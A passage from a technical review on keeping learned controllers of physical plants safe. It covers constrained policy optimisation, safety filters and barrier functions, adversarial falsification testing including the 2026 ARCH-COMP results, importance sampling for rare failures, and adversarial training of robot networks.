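The advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward action a brings than the current policy's average choice in state s, and Ac is the same quantity for cost. D is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the current policy and the new one, which measures how differently they act. The algorithm evaluates the averages on states that the current policy visited, so its estimates are reliable only for policies that behave similarly, and the second condition therefore keeps each step small. CPO also recalculates the constraint's Lagrange multiplier from scratch in every round, so the multiplier doesn't lag behind the policy. If an approximation error takes the policy over the limit, the next ordinary update can sometimes bring it back. When no update of the permitted size would meet the limit, CPO makes one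 aimed only at reducing the cost.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. This bound is weak for ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is about 1,400 times ε. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing unless ε is below about 0.07.

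CPO did much better in experiments than this bound suggests. It held the cost of a simulated point robot almost exactly at the limit and approximately enforced the limits for a four-legged robot and a humanoid. But it has to start from a policy that already meets the limit, and an untrained network on a real plant may not. The limit it enforces during learning also still applies only to the average cost.

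### How well the trained policies keep their limits

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven constrained methods on eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty, with ten training runs for each. It defines a policy as safe if its average cost per episode is below 25. A Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, was safe in 96 percent of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it earned the highest reward among safe policies in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the policy breaks the limit, did so in eight and was safe in 71 percent. FOCOPS, which like CPO restricts how far each update can move the policy, did so in six and was safe in 83 percent. Plain PPO, which ignores the cost, was safe in 12 percent.

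No method came out ahead in every case, and the ranking depends on implementation details. On a block-pushing task, lowering one PPO setting unrelated to safety raised the reward of three methods, including the Lagrangian one, from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of FOCOPS.

The threshold is also lenient. In several of the tasks, each step in violation adds 1 to the cost, so a policy that breaks its limit for 24 steps in every episode counts as safe. *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses a stricter measure, comparing methods by their safety probability instead of their expected cost, but a method needs a safety probability of only 50 percent for its reward to count as the best. Most of this work uses simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) tests the same family of algorithms, including CPO, on practical operations research problems, which are closer to running a plant. Its case studies are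 deterministic, however, so they do not test how the policies cope with random disturbances.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, try to train directly for the absence of violations. They point out that as violations become rare, a cost that only records violations gives the learner little to learn from. Their replacement is a risk function F that looks ahead:

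F(x) = s(x) + γ (1 − s(x)) E[ F(x′) ].

Here s(x) is zero while x is within the limits and rises towards 1 as a violation gets worse. F(x) is zero if the policy never breaks a limit when it starts from x. If s could only be 0 or 1 and the first violation came N steps later, F would be γᴺ. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps away gives F = 0.37, so the learner gets a signal long before the violation.

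Each round of training then produces two directions in which to adjust the network's parameters, one that raises the reward and one that lowers F. If the two are more than 90 degrees apart, they conflict, and the method removes from each the part that opposes the other and moves along a weighted sum of what remains. Hao and colleagues prove that a small enough step of this kind both raises the reward and lowers the risk. The proof assumes exact gradients, whereas training estimates them from samples. It also concerns risk averaged over starting states, and a lower average risk can still be well above zero.

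In an emergency-braking test with 15 starting states, Hao and colleagues' method always stopped in time, and the quantity it was designed to minimize was on average 1.05 percent above the optimum. CPO also always stopped in time, but the same quantity was 39 percent above the optimum. P3O, the Lagrangian version of PPO and another method, CUP, each failed to stop in time from at least one starting state. On four simulated robot navigation tasks, Hao and colleagues compared their method with seven others, four of which are in this table.

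| Episode violation rate (%) | PointGoal | CarGoal | DoggoGoal | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone-constrained method | 4.91 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 4.49 |
| Feasible region iteration | 4.78 | 6.56 | 8.29 | 83.55 |
| P3O | 17.44 | 12.62 | 1.76 | 7.34 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 46.50 | 48.47 | 3.29 | 17.63 |
| CPO | 50.17 | 46.89 | 4.79 | 26.12 |

The new method has the lowest violation rate on three tasks and is close to the lowest on PointGoal. Its lower violation rate came with less reward on RacecarGoal, where it earned 13.9 and CPO earned 17.7. The Lagrangian PPO that Tomilin and colleagues found safe in 96 percent of cases has a violation rate of nearly half on two of these tasks. The simulators and settings differ, but different definitions of "safe" probably explain much of the gap.

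These results come from simulations with five training runs per method, and the violation rates are far too high for infrastructure. If 0.30 percent of episodes contain a violation, the chance of at least one such episode in 100 is 26 percent. In the braking test, the learned risk boundary was also least accurate in regions rarely visited during training, and a plant in an emergency is likely to be in such a region.

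### Backup controllers and shields

A safeguard that acts at run time doesn't depend on what the network learned. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei et al., 2021) describes the oldest design of this kind covered here, the Simplex architecture, which pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified backup. The backup has a recovery region, a set of states from which it can keep the plant safe. The high-performance controller runs the plant until its next action could take the state out of that region, and then the backup takes over.

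The earlier system x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 5, |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2, has |x| ≤ 4 as its largest safe set. If the backup is u = −0.4x, the valve can follow this law only up to |x| = 2.5, where it reaches its limit. A designer who analyses only the linear law gets a recovery region of |x| ≤ 2.5 and has to exclude the learned controller from more than a third of the safe set. An analysis that includes the valve's limit shows that the same backup is safe up to |x| = 4.

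Zhong and colleagues describe a similar development in the literature. The elliptical regions that the original Simplex design used for linear backups were usually very conservative, and later work enlarged them with reachability analysis. Near the edge of the larger region, the backup could keep the plant safe but could no longer do the plant's job. Their own design, Safe-visor, extends the idea to random noise without a fixed bound, for which no bounded set is safe with certainty. Its supervisor rejects network actions that would break rules designed to preserve a chosen probability of safety. It can also enforce rules about sequences of events, such as "after an alarm, close the inlet before restarting the pump". Building the supervisor involves dividing the state space into cells, whose number grows exponentially with the number of variables, so large plants need a simplified model.

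Shielding is a related technique for systems with a finite number of states. The designer works out in advance which actions are safe in each state, and the shield blocks the rest. Suppose the valve in the example can only be set to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. At x = 3.5, without any action, the next state could be as high as 1.2 × 3.5 + 0.2 = 4.4. To stay within 4, u has to be −0.4 or lower, so the shield allows only −0.5 and −1.

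Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, apply the same principle to continuous motion. They use a theorem prover to prove which actions are safe, and let the learner choose only among those during and after training. A controller trained this way could explore without causing blackouts, as long as the model of the system is right. In preliminary experiments with a simple model of adaptive cruise control, the restriction also helped the learner find safe policies faster.

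Fulton and Platzer's system also checks each observed step against the model. If the controller applies −0.4 at x = 3.5, the model's range for the next state is 3.6 to 4.0. A reading of 4.1 means that the disturbance was larger than the designer assumed, the model is wrong or a sensor has failed. The system then lifts the restriction and lets the learner try any action, with a reward for returning to conditions that the model describes. This makes sense when the proof no longer applies and the verified actions may be dangerous. On a critical plant, handing control to an operator or a simple backup would usually be easier to defend than letting the learner experiment.

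### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch replaces the network's action entirely. A filter based on a control barrier function changes it only as much as safety requires. The barrier function B(x) is zero or negative inside the safe set and positive outside it. He, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *State-action control barrier functions*, define it for systems that move in steps. For every x in the safe set, some available action u must satisfy

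B(f(x, u)) ≤ β B(x),

where f(x, u) is the next state and β is a number between 0 and 1. Since B(x) is at most zero inside the set, so is B at the next state, and the plant remains safe. He and colleagues also give a basic version, in which the right-hand side is simply zero. When there are disturbances, the inequality has to hold for the worst of them.

At each step, the filter takes the learner's proposal u_L and solves

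minimise ‖u − u_L‖² over the available actions u, subject to B(f(x, u)) ≤ β B(x).

For the example, B(x) = |x| − 4. Using the basic version and the worst disturbance on each side, the problem is to minimise (u − u_L)² subject to

−1 ≤ u ≤ 1,

1.2x + u + 0.2 ≤ 4,

1.2x + u − 0.2 ≥ −4.

This is a quadratic program, meaning it has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, and standard software solves it quickly and reliably. Suppose the learner proposes u = +0.5 at x = 3.5. The second line requires u ≤ −0.4 and the third only requires u ≥ −8, so the allowed actions run from −1 to −0.4. The filter outputs −0.4, the allowed action closest to +0.5. The next state is then between 3.6 and 4.0. A Simplex switch would have applied the backup's full −1.

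A larger β makes the filter act earlier. With β = 0.5, the distance to the edge of the safe set can shrink by at most half in one step. At x = 3.5 that distance is 0.5, so the next state must be at least 0.25 from the edge, and the filter outputs −0.65.

The calculation stays this simple only if the constraint is linear in u. He and colleagues note that for nonlinear plants modelled in discrete time, the problem is usually not convex, so a solver can take too long or return a poor answer. They avoid this by training a function Q(x, u) of both state and action in a form that keeps the run-time problem convex. They have tested the method on a simulated pendulum between elastic walls.

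### Predictive safety filters

For many plants, nobody knows a good barrier function. A predictive safety filter needs only a small known safe set, which it extends by planning. Before passing on the learner's action, the filter searches for a sequence of later actions that keeps the plant within its limits and brings it into the small set after N steps. If such a plan exists, the action goes through. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the closest action that has such a plan. The region in which the filter can operate, according to He and colleagues, approaches the largest possible safe set as N grows.

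Suppose that engineers have only managed to prove that |x| ≤ 2 is safe in the example, and that later actions in the plan can respond to disturbances as they occur. The filter can then operate in states up to

|x| = 4 − 2 / 1.2ᴺ.

This is 3.20 for five steps, 3.68 for ten and 3.95 for twenty. A five-step filter finds no plan from x = 3.5. A ten-step filter finds one but brakes harder than the exact calculation requires.

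| Safeguard | Action applied at x = 3.5 when the learner proposes +0.5 | Range of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex with the larger recovery region | −1 | 3.00 to 3.40 |
| Predictive filter, 10 steps | −0.79 | 3.21 to 3.61 |
| Barrier function, β = 0.5 | −0.65 | 3.35 to 3.75 |
| Predictive filter, 20 steps | −0.46 | 3.54 to 3.94 |
| Barrier function, basic version | −0.4 | 3.60 to 4.00 |

All five keep the state within 4. A longer plan gives the learner more freedom but takes more computation at every step, and the filter has to finish before the next action is due. A barrier function moves most of that computation to the design stage.

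### What a filter guarantees

The state stays in the safe set at every step, whatever the network proposes, if five conditions hold. The state must start in the safe set, the plant must follow the model with every disturbance inside its bound, the filter must know the true state, the safe set must be correct, and the actuator must carry out the filtered action on time. The guarantee holds because every state in the set has at least one allowed action, and every allowed action leads to another state in the set.

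This guarantee is stronger than anything in the first half of this section, because it applies to every step instead of an average and doesn't depend on the quality of the training. It covers only safety, so if the network always proposes poor actions, the plant will stay safe but run badly.

The guarantee also depends on its assumptions, and a small error in them can break it. If the growth factor in the example is 1.25 instead of 1.2, a difference of about 4 percent, the true safe set is only |x| ≤ 3.2. A filter that still uses |x| ≤ 4 can let the state reach 4. The worst disturbance then pushes it to 4.2, 4.45, 4.76 and 5.15 despite full braking, which violates the constraint.

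A wrong measurement can do the same. If the sensor reads 3.5 when the state is really 3.6, the filter's action of −0.4 can lead to 4.12, which is outside the set. An engineer who knows the sensor can be off by 0.1 can make the filter require −0.52 at a reading of 3.5. A margin like this does not help if the sensor is stuck at zero, because the filter then does not act.

Some engineers learn the model itself from data. In *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics and Control*, Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues (2025) warn that models from unconstrained deep learning can violate basic physics, and describe ways to build in conservation laws, either exactly or through penalties during training. A tank model with exact conservation cannot predict water appearing from nowhere, but it can still be wrong about how much the pump delivers, so a filter that uses it needs a bound on the remaining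 error. For plants with many variables, the safe set is often approximate too, which is largely why aircraft with learned safety overrides still collided in the tests by Givens and colleagues.

### Objections to safety filters

Most of the caution for which filters are criticised comes from choices that the engineer can revise, such as an uncertainty set that is too large, a small recovery region or a high β. He et al. say that hand-made barrier functions are often overly conservative and that others are unsafe. In the example, the basic filter blocks only actions that could take the state out of the safe set. Guarding against the worst disturbance requires this restriction, so any controller with the same guarantee would need it too.

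A filter might also disrupt learning, because the learner sees the results of actions it didn't choose. At x = 3.5, for example, it proposes +0.5 but the plant receives −0.4. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that this need not reduce the performance the learner eventually reaches if the filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe ones. Intuitively, the learner can treat the filter as part of the plant. The best safe policy is still available because the filter doesn't change it, and no proposal can lead to anything better than a safe action. In tests on simulated robots, filtered learning had no violations when the filter was valid, and its reward matched or beat that of the baselines.

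The result concerns performance after unlimited training, not how quickly the learner reaches it. It also assumes an ideal filter. If the best safe action at x = 3.5 were −0.4, a filter with β = 0.5 would prevent the learner from using it, however long training lasted.

Training with a filter also makes the policy depend on it. With the filter in place, a proposal of +0.5 at x = 3.5 has the same effect as −0.4, so training gives the learner no incentive to avoid +0.5. If an operator later removes the filter, that proposal takes the state to between 4.5 and 4.9, where full braking may no longer prevent a violation. The paper therefore recommends deploying the policy with the same filter used in training.

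A filter can run out of allowed actions, and this is the hardest objection to answer. At x = 4.2, returning to the safe set under the worst disturbance would take u = −1.24, but the valve can only deliver −1, so the quadratic program has no solution. A correct filter keeps the plant out of such a state while its assumptions hold, but a disturbance larger than assumed or a corrected sensor reading can put the plant there. He and colleagues warn that with an approximate barrier function, the program can lose its solution even without such an event. In Fulton and Platzer's formal description, the learning process stops when no action is allowed, but a real plant keeps running.

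He and colleagues reduce the danger by designing the barrier function with a margin λ. From every state in the set, some action must bring B down to −λ or lower, so an approximation error doesn't matter if it is small enough compared with λ. For the worst disturbance in the example, the margin shrinks the safe set to |x| ≤ 4 − 5λ. A margin of 0.1 removes an eighth of the set, and a margin above about 0.63 leaves no safe set.

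In the remaining cases, a designer can let the program break the constraint by as little as possible. At x = 4.2 this gives u = −1, and the next state is between 3.84 and 4.24, so the plant may or may not recover. A chemical reactor can have a separate emergency shutdown for this situation. A power grid has no equally safe state to fall back on, because disconnecting customers is one of the failures the filter is meant to prevent.

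## How do adversarial tests find failures, and does training on them help?

A safety filter's guarantee holds only if all its assumptions do, and many learned controllers run without a filter. Engineers therefore also test the whole closed loop in a simulator, with disturbances chosen to make it fail. Most of these tests treat the controller as a *black box*. A search algorithm sets the disturbances, runs the simulation and uses only the outcome, so the same method works for a simple rule or a neural network with a million parameters. The test can also include the controller's filter, if it has one.

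*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system violate its specification. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the most probable of these sequences. Failure probability estimation computes how often the system will fail when disturbances occur at their natural rates.

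In the water tank example, falsification might return a day when a main bursts, the pump breaks down and firefighters draw water, all at the same time. That is a real failure, but an operator may reasonably decide not to design for it. Most-likely failure analysis would return a single burst main while the controller is holding the level at 1.5 metres, which is a reason to retrain the controller. Only an estimate of the failure probability, such as one outage in twenty years, can show whether the plant meets a target failure rate.

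### Signal temporal logic

When failures are rare, nearly all simulations with randomly chosen disturbances end without one. To find failures in fewer simulations, a search needs a number for how close each run came to failing. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary over time, provides this number. Its formulas combine inequalities such as v ≥ 0.95 with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each of which applies over a time interval.

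Let v be the voltage on a line divided by its nominal value. A requirement that tolerates short dips is

□[0,4] ◇[0,2] (0.95 ≤ v ≤ 1.05).

It means that at every moment in the first four seconds, the voltage is within its limits at some point in the next two seconds.

The *robustness* ρ of a trajectory is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The calculation starts from the inequalities. For v ≥ 0.95, the robustness is v − 0.95. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the smallest value in its interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. With one reading per second, a dip might look like this:

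| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage v | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Margin to the nearer limit | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Best margin from now to 2 s later | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | | |

The smallest number in the last row is 0.01, so the trajectory barely meets the requirement. If the voltage at 5 seconds had been 0.94, the robustness would have been −0.01. A stricter requirement that the voltage never leave its limits has a robustness of −0.02 on the same data.

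Robustness can be a poor guide for a search when a requirement combines quantities of different scales. Suppose the voltage must stay in its band and a line's current must stay below 400 amperes. If the voltage margin is 0.02 and the current margin is 50, the robustness of the combined requirement is the smaller value, 0.02. Raising the current then doesn't lower the robustness until the current is within 0.02 amperes of its limit. Corso and colleagues suggest rescaling the variables, which requires knowing their ranges, or measuring the robustness of each one separately.

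### Driving the robustness below zero

Suppose training has produced the policy u = −0.23x for the earlier example system x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.2. The state must satisfy |x| ≤ 5 throughout a 60-step test, so the robustness is 5 minus the largest |x| in the run. If each disturbance is an independent random number between −0.2 and 0.2, the state typically stays within about 0.5 of zero. The limit is more than ten standard deviations away, so millions of random simulations would find no failures.

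An optimiser could start with no disturbance, which gives a robustness of 5, and try small changes. Pushing the state upwards at any step lowers the robustness, so the optimiser keeps those changes and increases them. A constant disturbance of 0.1 lowers the robustness to 2.2, and one of 0.15 lowers it to 0.8. At 0.2, the state passes 5 on the 41st step. The policy is unsafe, although a suitable policy could have kept the state within 4.

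Realistic simulators are slower and less regular than this. *Bayesian optimisation* suits cases where each simulation takes a long time. It fits a Gaussian process, the statistical model with error bars described earlier, to the robustness values found so far, and uses it to choose the next simulation. One common rule subtracts twice the error bar from each candidate's predicted robustness and picks the candidate with the lowest result. If candidate A has a predicted robustness of 0.03 ± 0.005 and candidate B 0.04 ± 0.03, the results are 0.02 and −0.02, so B is simulated next. B's predicted robustness is higher, but its larger error bar means it has a much better chance of turning out negative.

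Searching over whole sequences of disturbances becomes harder as they get longer, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. *Adaptive stress testing* instead uses reinforcement learning to build a sequence one step at a time. The learner acts as the opponent, choosing disturbances and earning a reward for causing a failure and for doing so with likely disturbances. If the disturbances are independent, the log probability of a sequence is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps, so the opponent can receive the reward for likelihood at every step.

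The best-known application of adversarial testing is to ACAS X, which advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Lee and colleagues searched for such encounters in 2015 with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial sequences and runs more simulations on the branches with the most reward so far. According to an overview from the Stanford AI Lab, they found failures without access to the simulator's internal state, by controlling only the seed of its random number generator. A manufacturer could therefore submit a product for such a test without revealing how it works.

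The most likely failure depends on the probability model. In the example, a push of +0.2 for 41 steps in a row is almost impossible if the disturbances are independent, but it may happen every summer if w represents demand during a heatwave.

### The 2026 falsification competition

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for tools that test and verify cyber-physical systems, has a category for falsification. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools on models that include a car's automatic transmission, a pacemaker and a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. Each tool had ten tries per requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per try. The teams ran their own experiments, and the organisers then replayed most of the reported failures to check them.

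Four of the tools take very different approaches. CRLFal trains an opponent by reinforcement learning and rewards it for behaviour that contributes to a violation. ForeSee works on one part of a requirement at a time, which avoids the problem of parts having different scales. GLLMPro uses a large language model, a version of GPT-5, to propose inputs based on earlier results. Ψ-TaLiRo's ConBO-LS method uses Bayesian optimisation. The table gives the number of successful tries out of ten and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful tries.

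| Requirement | Random search | CRLFal | ForeSee | GLLMPro | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 10 (31) | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 for 10 s | 10 (19) | 10 (21) | 7 (52) | 10 (1) | 10 (14) |
| If engine speed stays below 3,000, car's speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 10 (472) | 10 (53) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
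| Spacing rule for a line of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (5) | 10 (52) | 7 (251) | 10 (32) |

Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner, and the comparison is uneven. For example, CRLFal stopped after 100 simulations, and ConBO-LS split one budget across all of a model's requirements. Many of the benchmarks are also easy. Random search succeeded in all ten tries on 15 of the 22 requirements for which it has a result, and it did better than the language model on the spacing rule.

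The speed limit of 120 is a case where guidance helps. Exceeding it probably takes nearly full throttle and no braking for most of the 20 seconds. Throttle and brake are each set every 5 seconds, so an input consists of eight numbers. If each had to fall in the most extreme quarter of its range, a random input would succeed once in 65,536 attempts on average. A language model can guess that full throttle makes a car go fast. It may also recognize the benchmark from its training data, since the transmission model has been public for a decade and GLLMPro's prompts kept the original signal names.

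Replaying the failures also exposes false ones. FalCAuN, another entrant, samples signals only at intervals, so some of the failures it reported turned out not to be failures when the validator checked the signals between samples. Anyone with the simulator can check a reported failure by running it again, but a report that a tool found no failure is much harder to interpret.

### What a clean record proves

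Suppose a controller goes through n independent trials without failing. If its true probability of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. After a thousand trials without a failure, the bound is about 0.3 percent. For the one-in-a-billion baseline, the rule gives the three billion trials mentioned earlier. If each trial is an hour of operation, a single plant would need 342,000 years. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers then fix the cause, they have changed the controller, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

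A thousand computers, each simulating the plant a thousand times faster than real time, could run the required test hours in about four months. The bound would then apply to the simulator, and to the real plant only as far as the simulator matches it.

The trials must also represent the conditions that the controller will face. For the speed limit of 120 in the competition, ten random searches ran 15,000 simulations without a failure. By the 3/n rule, fewer than one random input in 5,000 breaks the limit. That bound may well be correct, but it applies only to a driver who moves the pedals at random. GLLMPro broke the limit with its first input in every try.

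The 3/n rule doesn't apply when an adversarial search finds no failures, because the search chooses each trial based on earlier ones. How strongly such a result supports safety depends on how good the search was, which is hard to know. In 2026, no tool that reported a result for the steam condenser pushed its pressure out of the permitted range. A year earlier, a tool called FReaK, which did not enter in 2026, had done so in all ten tries, after 45 simulations on average. The Stanford AI Lab overview lists as an open question how sure one can be of safety when no failure has been found.

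Part-X, a second method in Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of the input space leads to failure, with a 95 percent confidence interval. It does this by dividing the space into regions and modelling the robustness in each. One requirement in the competition was that the transmission stay in second gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. When inputs had to follow a fixed format, random search found a violation after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that about 1.3 percent of inputs fail. Part-X also found violations in all ten tries, yet its upper bound on the failing share was zero. The cause is unclear because Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these bounds in depth, but a bound that rules out failures the same tool found cannot support a safety case.

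### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* estimates small probabilities with far fewer simulations by making failures artificially common and then correcting for it. The simulator draws disturbances from a distribution q that favours dangerous ones, and each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x), the ratio of its true probability to its probability in the test. The estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/n) Σ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ), summed over the runs that failed.

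Suppose a grid blacks out only if three particular faults occur in the same hour, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in any hour. Blackouts then occur once in a billion hours on average, and an engineer would need 100 billion hours of ordinary simulation to estimate that rate within about 10 percent. If the simulation instead draws faults from a distribution q that gives each a probability of one half, one simulated hour in eight ends in a blackout. To correct for the inflated fault probabilities, each blackout is given a weight of (0.001/0.5)³, or 8 in a billion. Multiplying that weight by the one-in-eight frequency recovers the true rate of one in a billion. About 700 simulated hours give the same precision.

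In practice, nobody knows the dangerous combinations beforehand, so the algorithm has to learn q. The cross-entropy method, for example, runs a batch of simulations, keeps those that came closest to failure, shifts q towards them and repeats.

The saving depends on assumptions that the simulations don't test. If each fault really has a chance of 1 in 500, the true blackout rate is eight times the estimate. If a severe storm causes all three faults together once in a million hours, the true rate is about a thousand times the estimate. More simulation won't reveal either error, because both are in p, which comes from data or expert judgement.

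The distribution q can also miss a way of failing. Suppose a fourth fault has a 1 in 10 million chance of occurring each hour and can black out the grid on its own. If q leaves its probability unchanged, 700 simulated hours will almost certainly not include it. The engineer would report a rate of one in a billion with a narrow error bar, when the true rate is a hundred times higher. Running a broad falsification search first reduces this risk, because each new kind of failure it finds shows where q should place more weight.

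Importance sampling therefore makes it practical to compute a one-in-a-billion failure rate, but not to establish it from evidence. The three billion hours of testing required no knowledge of how often each fault occurs. Importance sampling removes the need for most of those hours but requires the fault frequencies, which are the hardest part to obtain when faults are rare.

### Training against an opponent

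Scenarios that make a policy fail can also be used to train it. *Robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the policy together with an opponent that disturbs the system and gains whatever reward the policy loses. The two take turns improving, so the policy keeps facing disturbances aimed at its current weaknesses. This approximates the min-max problem of worst-case design, but without its guarantee. The guarantee requires the true worst disturbance for each policy, which the opponent may not have learned to produce.

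*Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2020) uses STL robustness as the score in such a game. One neural network, the attacker, sets the environment to lower the robustness, and another, the defender, controls the system to keep it high. In one experiment, the defender had to balance a pole on a cart while following a moving target, and the attacker controlled the target and the friction of the track. In 1,000 ten-second runs from random starting states, the defender met both requirements every time. A classical robust controller did worse overall and failed in a few cases, although the low rate of 20 control actions per second may have disadvantaged it.

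By the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a failure put the defender's failure rate below about 0.3 percent against this attacker, the one it had trained with. Bortolussi and colleagues also tried environments that did not react to the cart. They state that their method gives no worst-case guarantee and suggest adding a shield.

The training score also allows some risk. It adds up the robustness over many short stretches of a run instead of taking the minimum, because under the minimum a single bad moment would cancel the credit for good control everywhere else. Under the sum, a policy with a robustness of 0.05 on 199 stretches and −0.5 on one scores 9.45, while a policy with 0.04 on all 200 scores 8. The higher-scoring policy would fail the final tests, which used the strict criterion.

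A policy trained to resist one kind of opponent can also remain weak against another. Suppose the valve in the example system is strong enough never to reach its limit, and the opponent has only learned to push steadily in one direction. The policy u = −0.23x fails against this opponent, so training strengthens the response. At u = −2.17x, a steady push of 0.2 never moves the state more than 0.2 from zero, so the policy looks very safe. But it overcorrects, turning each deviation into one almost as large on the other side. An opponent that reverses its push at every step amplifies this swing until the state passes 5 on the 46th step. With u = −1.2x, which cancels the previous deviation exactly, neither opponent could move the state more than 0.2 from zero.

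A policy's success against its training opponent is therefore weak evidence of safety. A better test trains a new opponent against the finished policy, or uses several different kinds of search tool. In the competition, one tool often quickly found violations of requirements for which another tool had found none.

### Hardened networks that performed worse

Another form of adversarial training alters the network's inputs instead of the physical system. For each training example, it looks for a small change to the input, no larger than ε, that does the most damage, and then trains the network to give the right answer anyway. The formal problem is

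minimise over θ the average over i of max { L(yᵢ, f_θ(xᵢ + μ)) : ‖μ‖ ≤ ε },

where f_θ is the network with parameters θ, yᵢ is the correct answer for input xᵢ, μ is the change and L measures the error.

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, tested adversarial training on a real robot that follows a person. People switched the robot on and off with hand gestures, which a network recognised in camera images. In seven test scenarios, the normally trained version misread two gestures in ways that changed what the robot did. A version trained to withstand changes of one brightness step out of 255 also misread two, and a version trained to withstand changes of two steps, which people cannot see, misread 18.

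A second network turned 541 laser distance readings into one of seven movements. Its training enforced an explicit safety constraint that the robot must not drive forward when something is within 20 centimetres in front of it. The training also used mathematical bounds to prove that the network met this constraint.

| Training | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
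| Constraint applies if three neighbouring readings show an obstacle | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Constraint applies if one reading does | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| As above, with the other readings allowed a wider range | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

Seven runs are too few to distinguish 7 successes from 5 with confidence, but the fall to zero is clear. The standard network had a perfect record in the ordinary scenarios, but Lechner and colleagues found altered laser readings that made it choose "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The other three networks provably could not do this. An engineer relying on the ordinary scenarios would therefore have picked the only network without a safety guarantee.

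Training with the constraint limited errors inside the region it covers but caused extra mistakes outside, mainly near the boundary. The 2021 paper also derives this pattern in theory. The two less strict constrained networks failed only while driving forward, where a free path and a blocked one can look alike. A plant controller faces a similar difficulty near the edge of its safe set, where a small change in the measurement requires a clearly different action.

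In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) asked whether newer techniques keep adversarial training from reducing ordinary accuracy. They tested 456 models with larger networks, the vision transformer architecture, smoother activation functions, adjusted training settings and a method that also perturbs the network's parameters during training. They concluded that the loss of ordinary accuracy still outweighs the improvements from these techniques by an order of magnitude.

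In a driving simulator, most normally trained networks completed all 200 test runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. No network trained against large adversarial input changes could drive safely. Adversarially trained networks also did worse than normally trained ones in autumn scenes, which none of the networks had seen in training, so resistance to tiny artificial changes had not made them better at handling natural ones.

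The gesture results are more encouraging than the overall conclusion. The comparison is between accuracy on attacked images and accuracy on unaltered images from a new collection.

| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (24 million parameters) | Standard | 2.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet50 | Hardened, ε = 4 | 77.0% | 68.6% |
| Small vision transformer (22 million) | Standard | 0.8% | 94.1% |
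| Large vision transformer (304 million) | Standard | 20.8% | 85.9% |
| Large vision transformer | Hardened, ε = 8, with perturbed parameters | 89.7% | 88.9% |

Hardening the largest network raised its accuracy under attack from 21 to 90 percent without reducing its accuracy on new images. On those images, the hardened network was still about 5 percentage points less accurate than the best standard network. The loss of accuracy from hardening thus seems to depend heavily on the size of the network and the training method. These figures come from a single type of attack, so they don't show how the large network would fare against a different one.

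The constrained laser network improved much less. Even when made 16 times larger, it reached only 78.7 percent accuracy under the mildest constraint, below the 80 percent the robot had needed to perform acceptably. A safety filter would probably work better here. The rule against driving towards a nearby obstacle depends on only a few laser readings, so a separate check could enforce it by blocking "forward" whenever one of them is under 20 centimetres. The standard network could then keep its full accuracy everywhere else.

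## Can a single decision of a neural network policy be proved safe?

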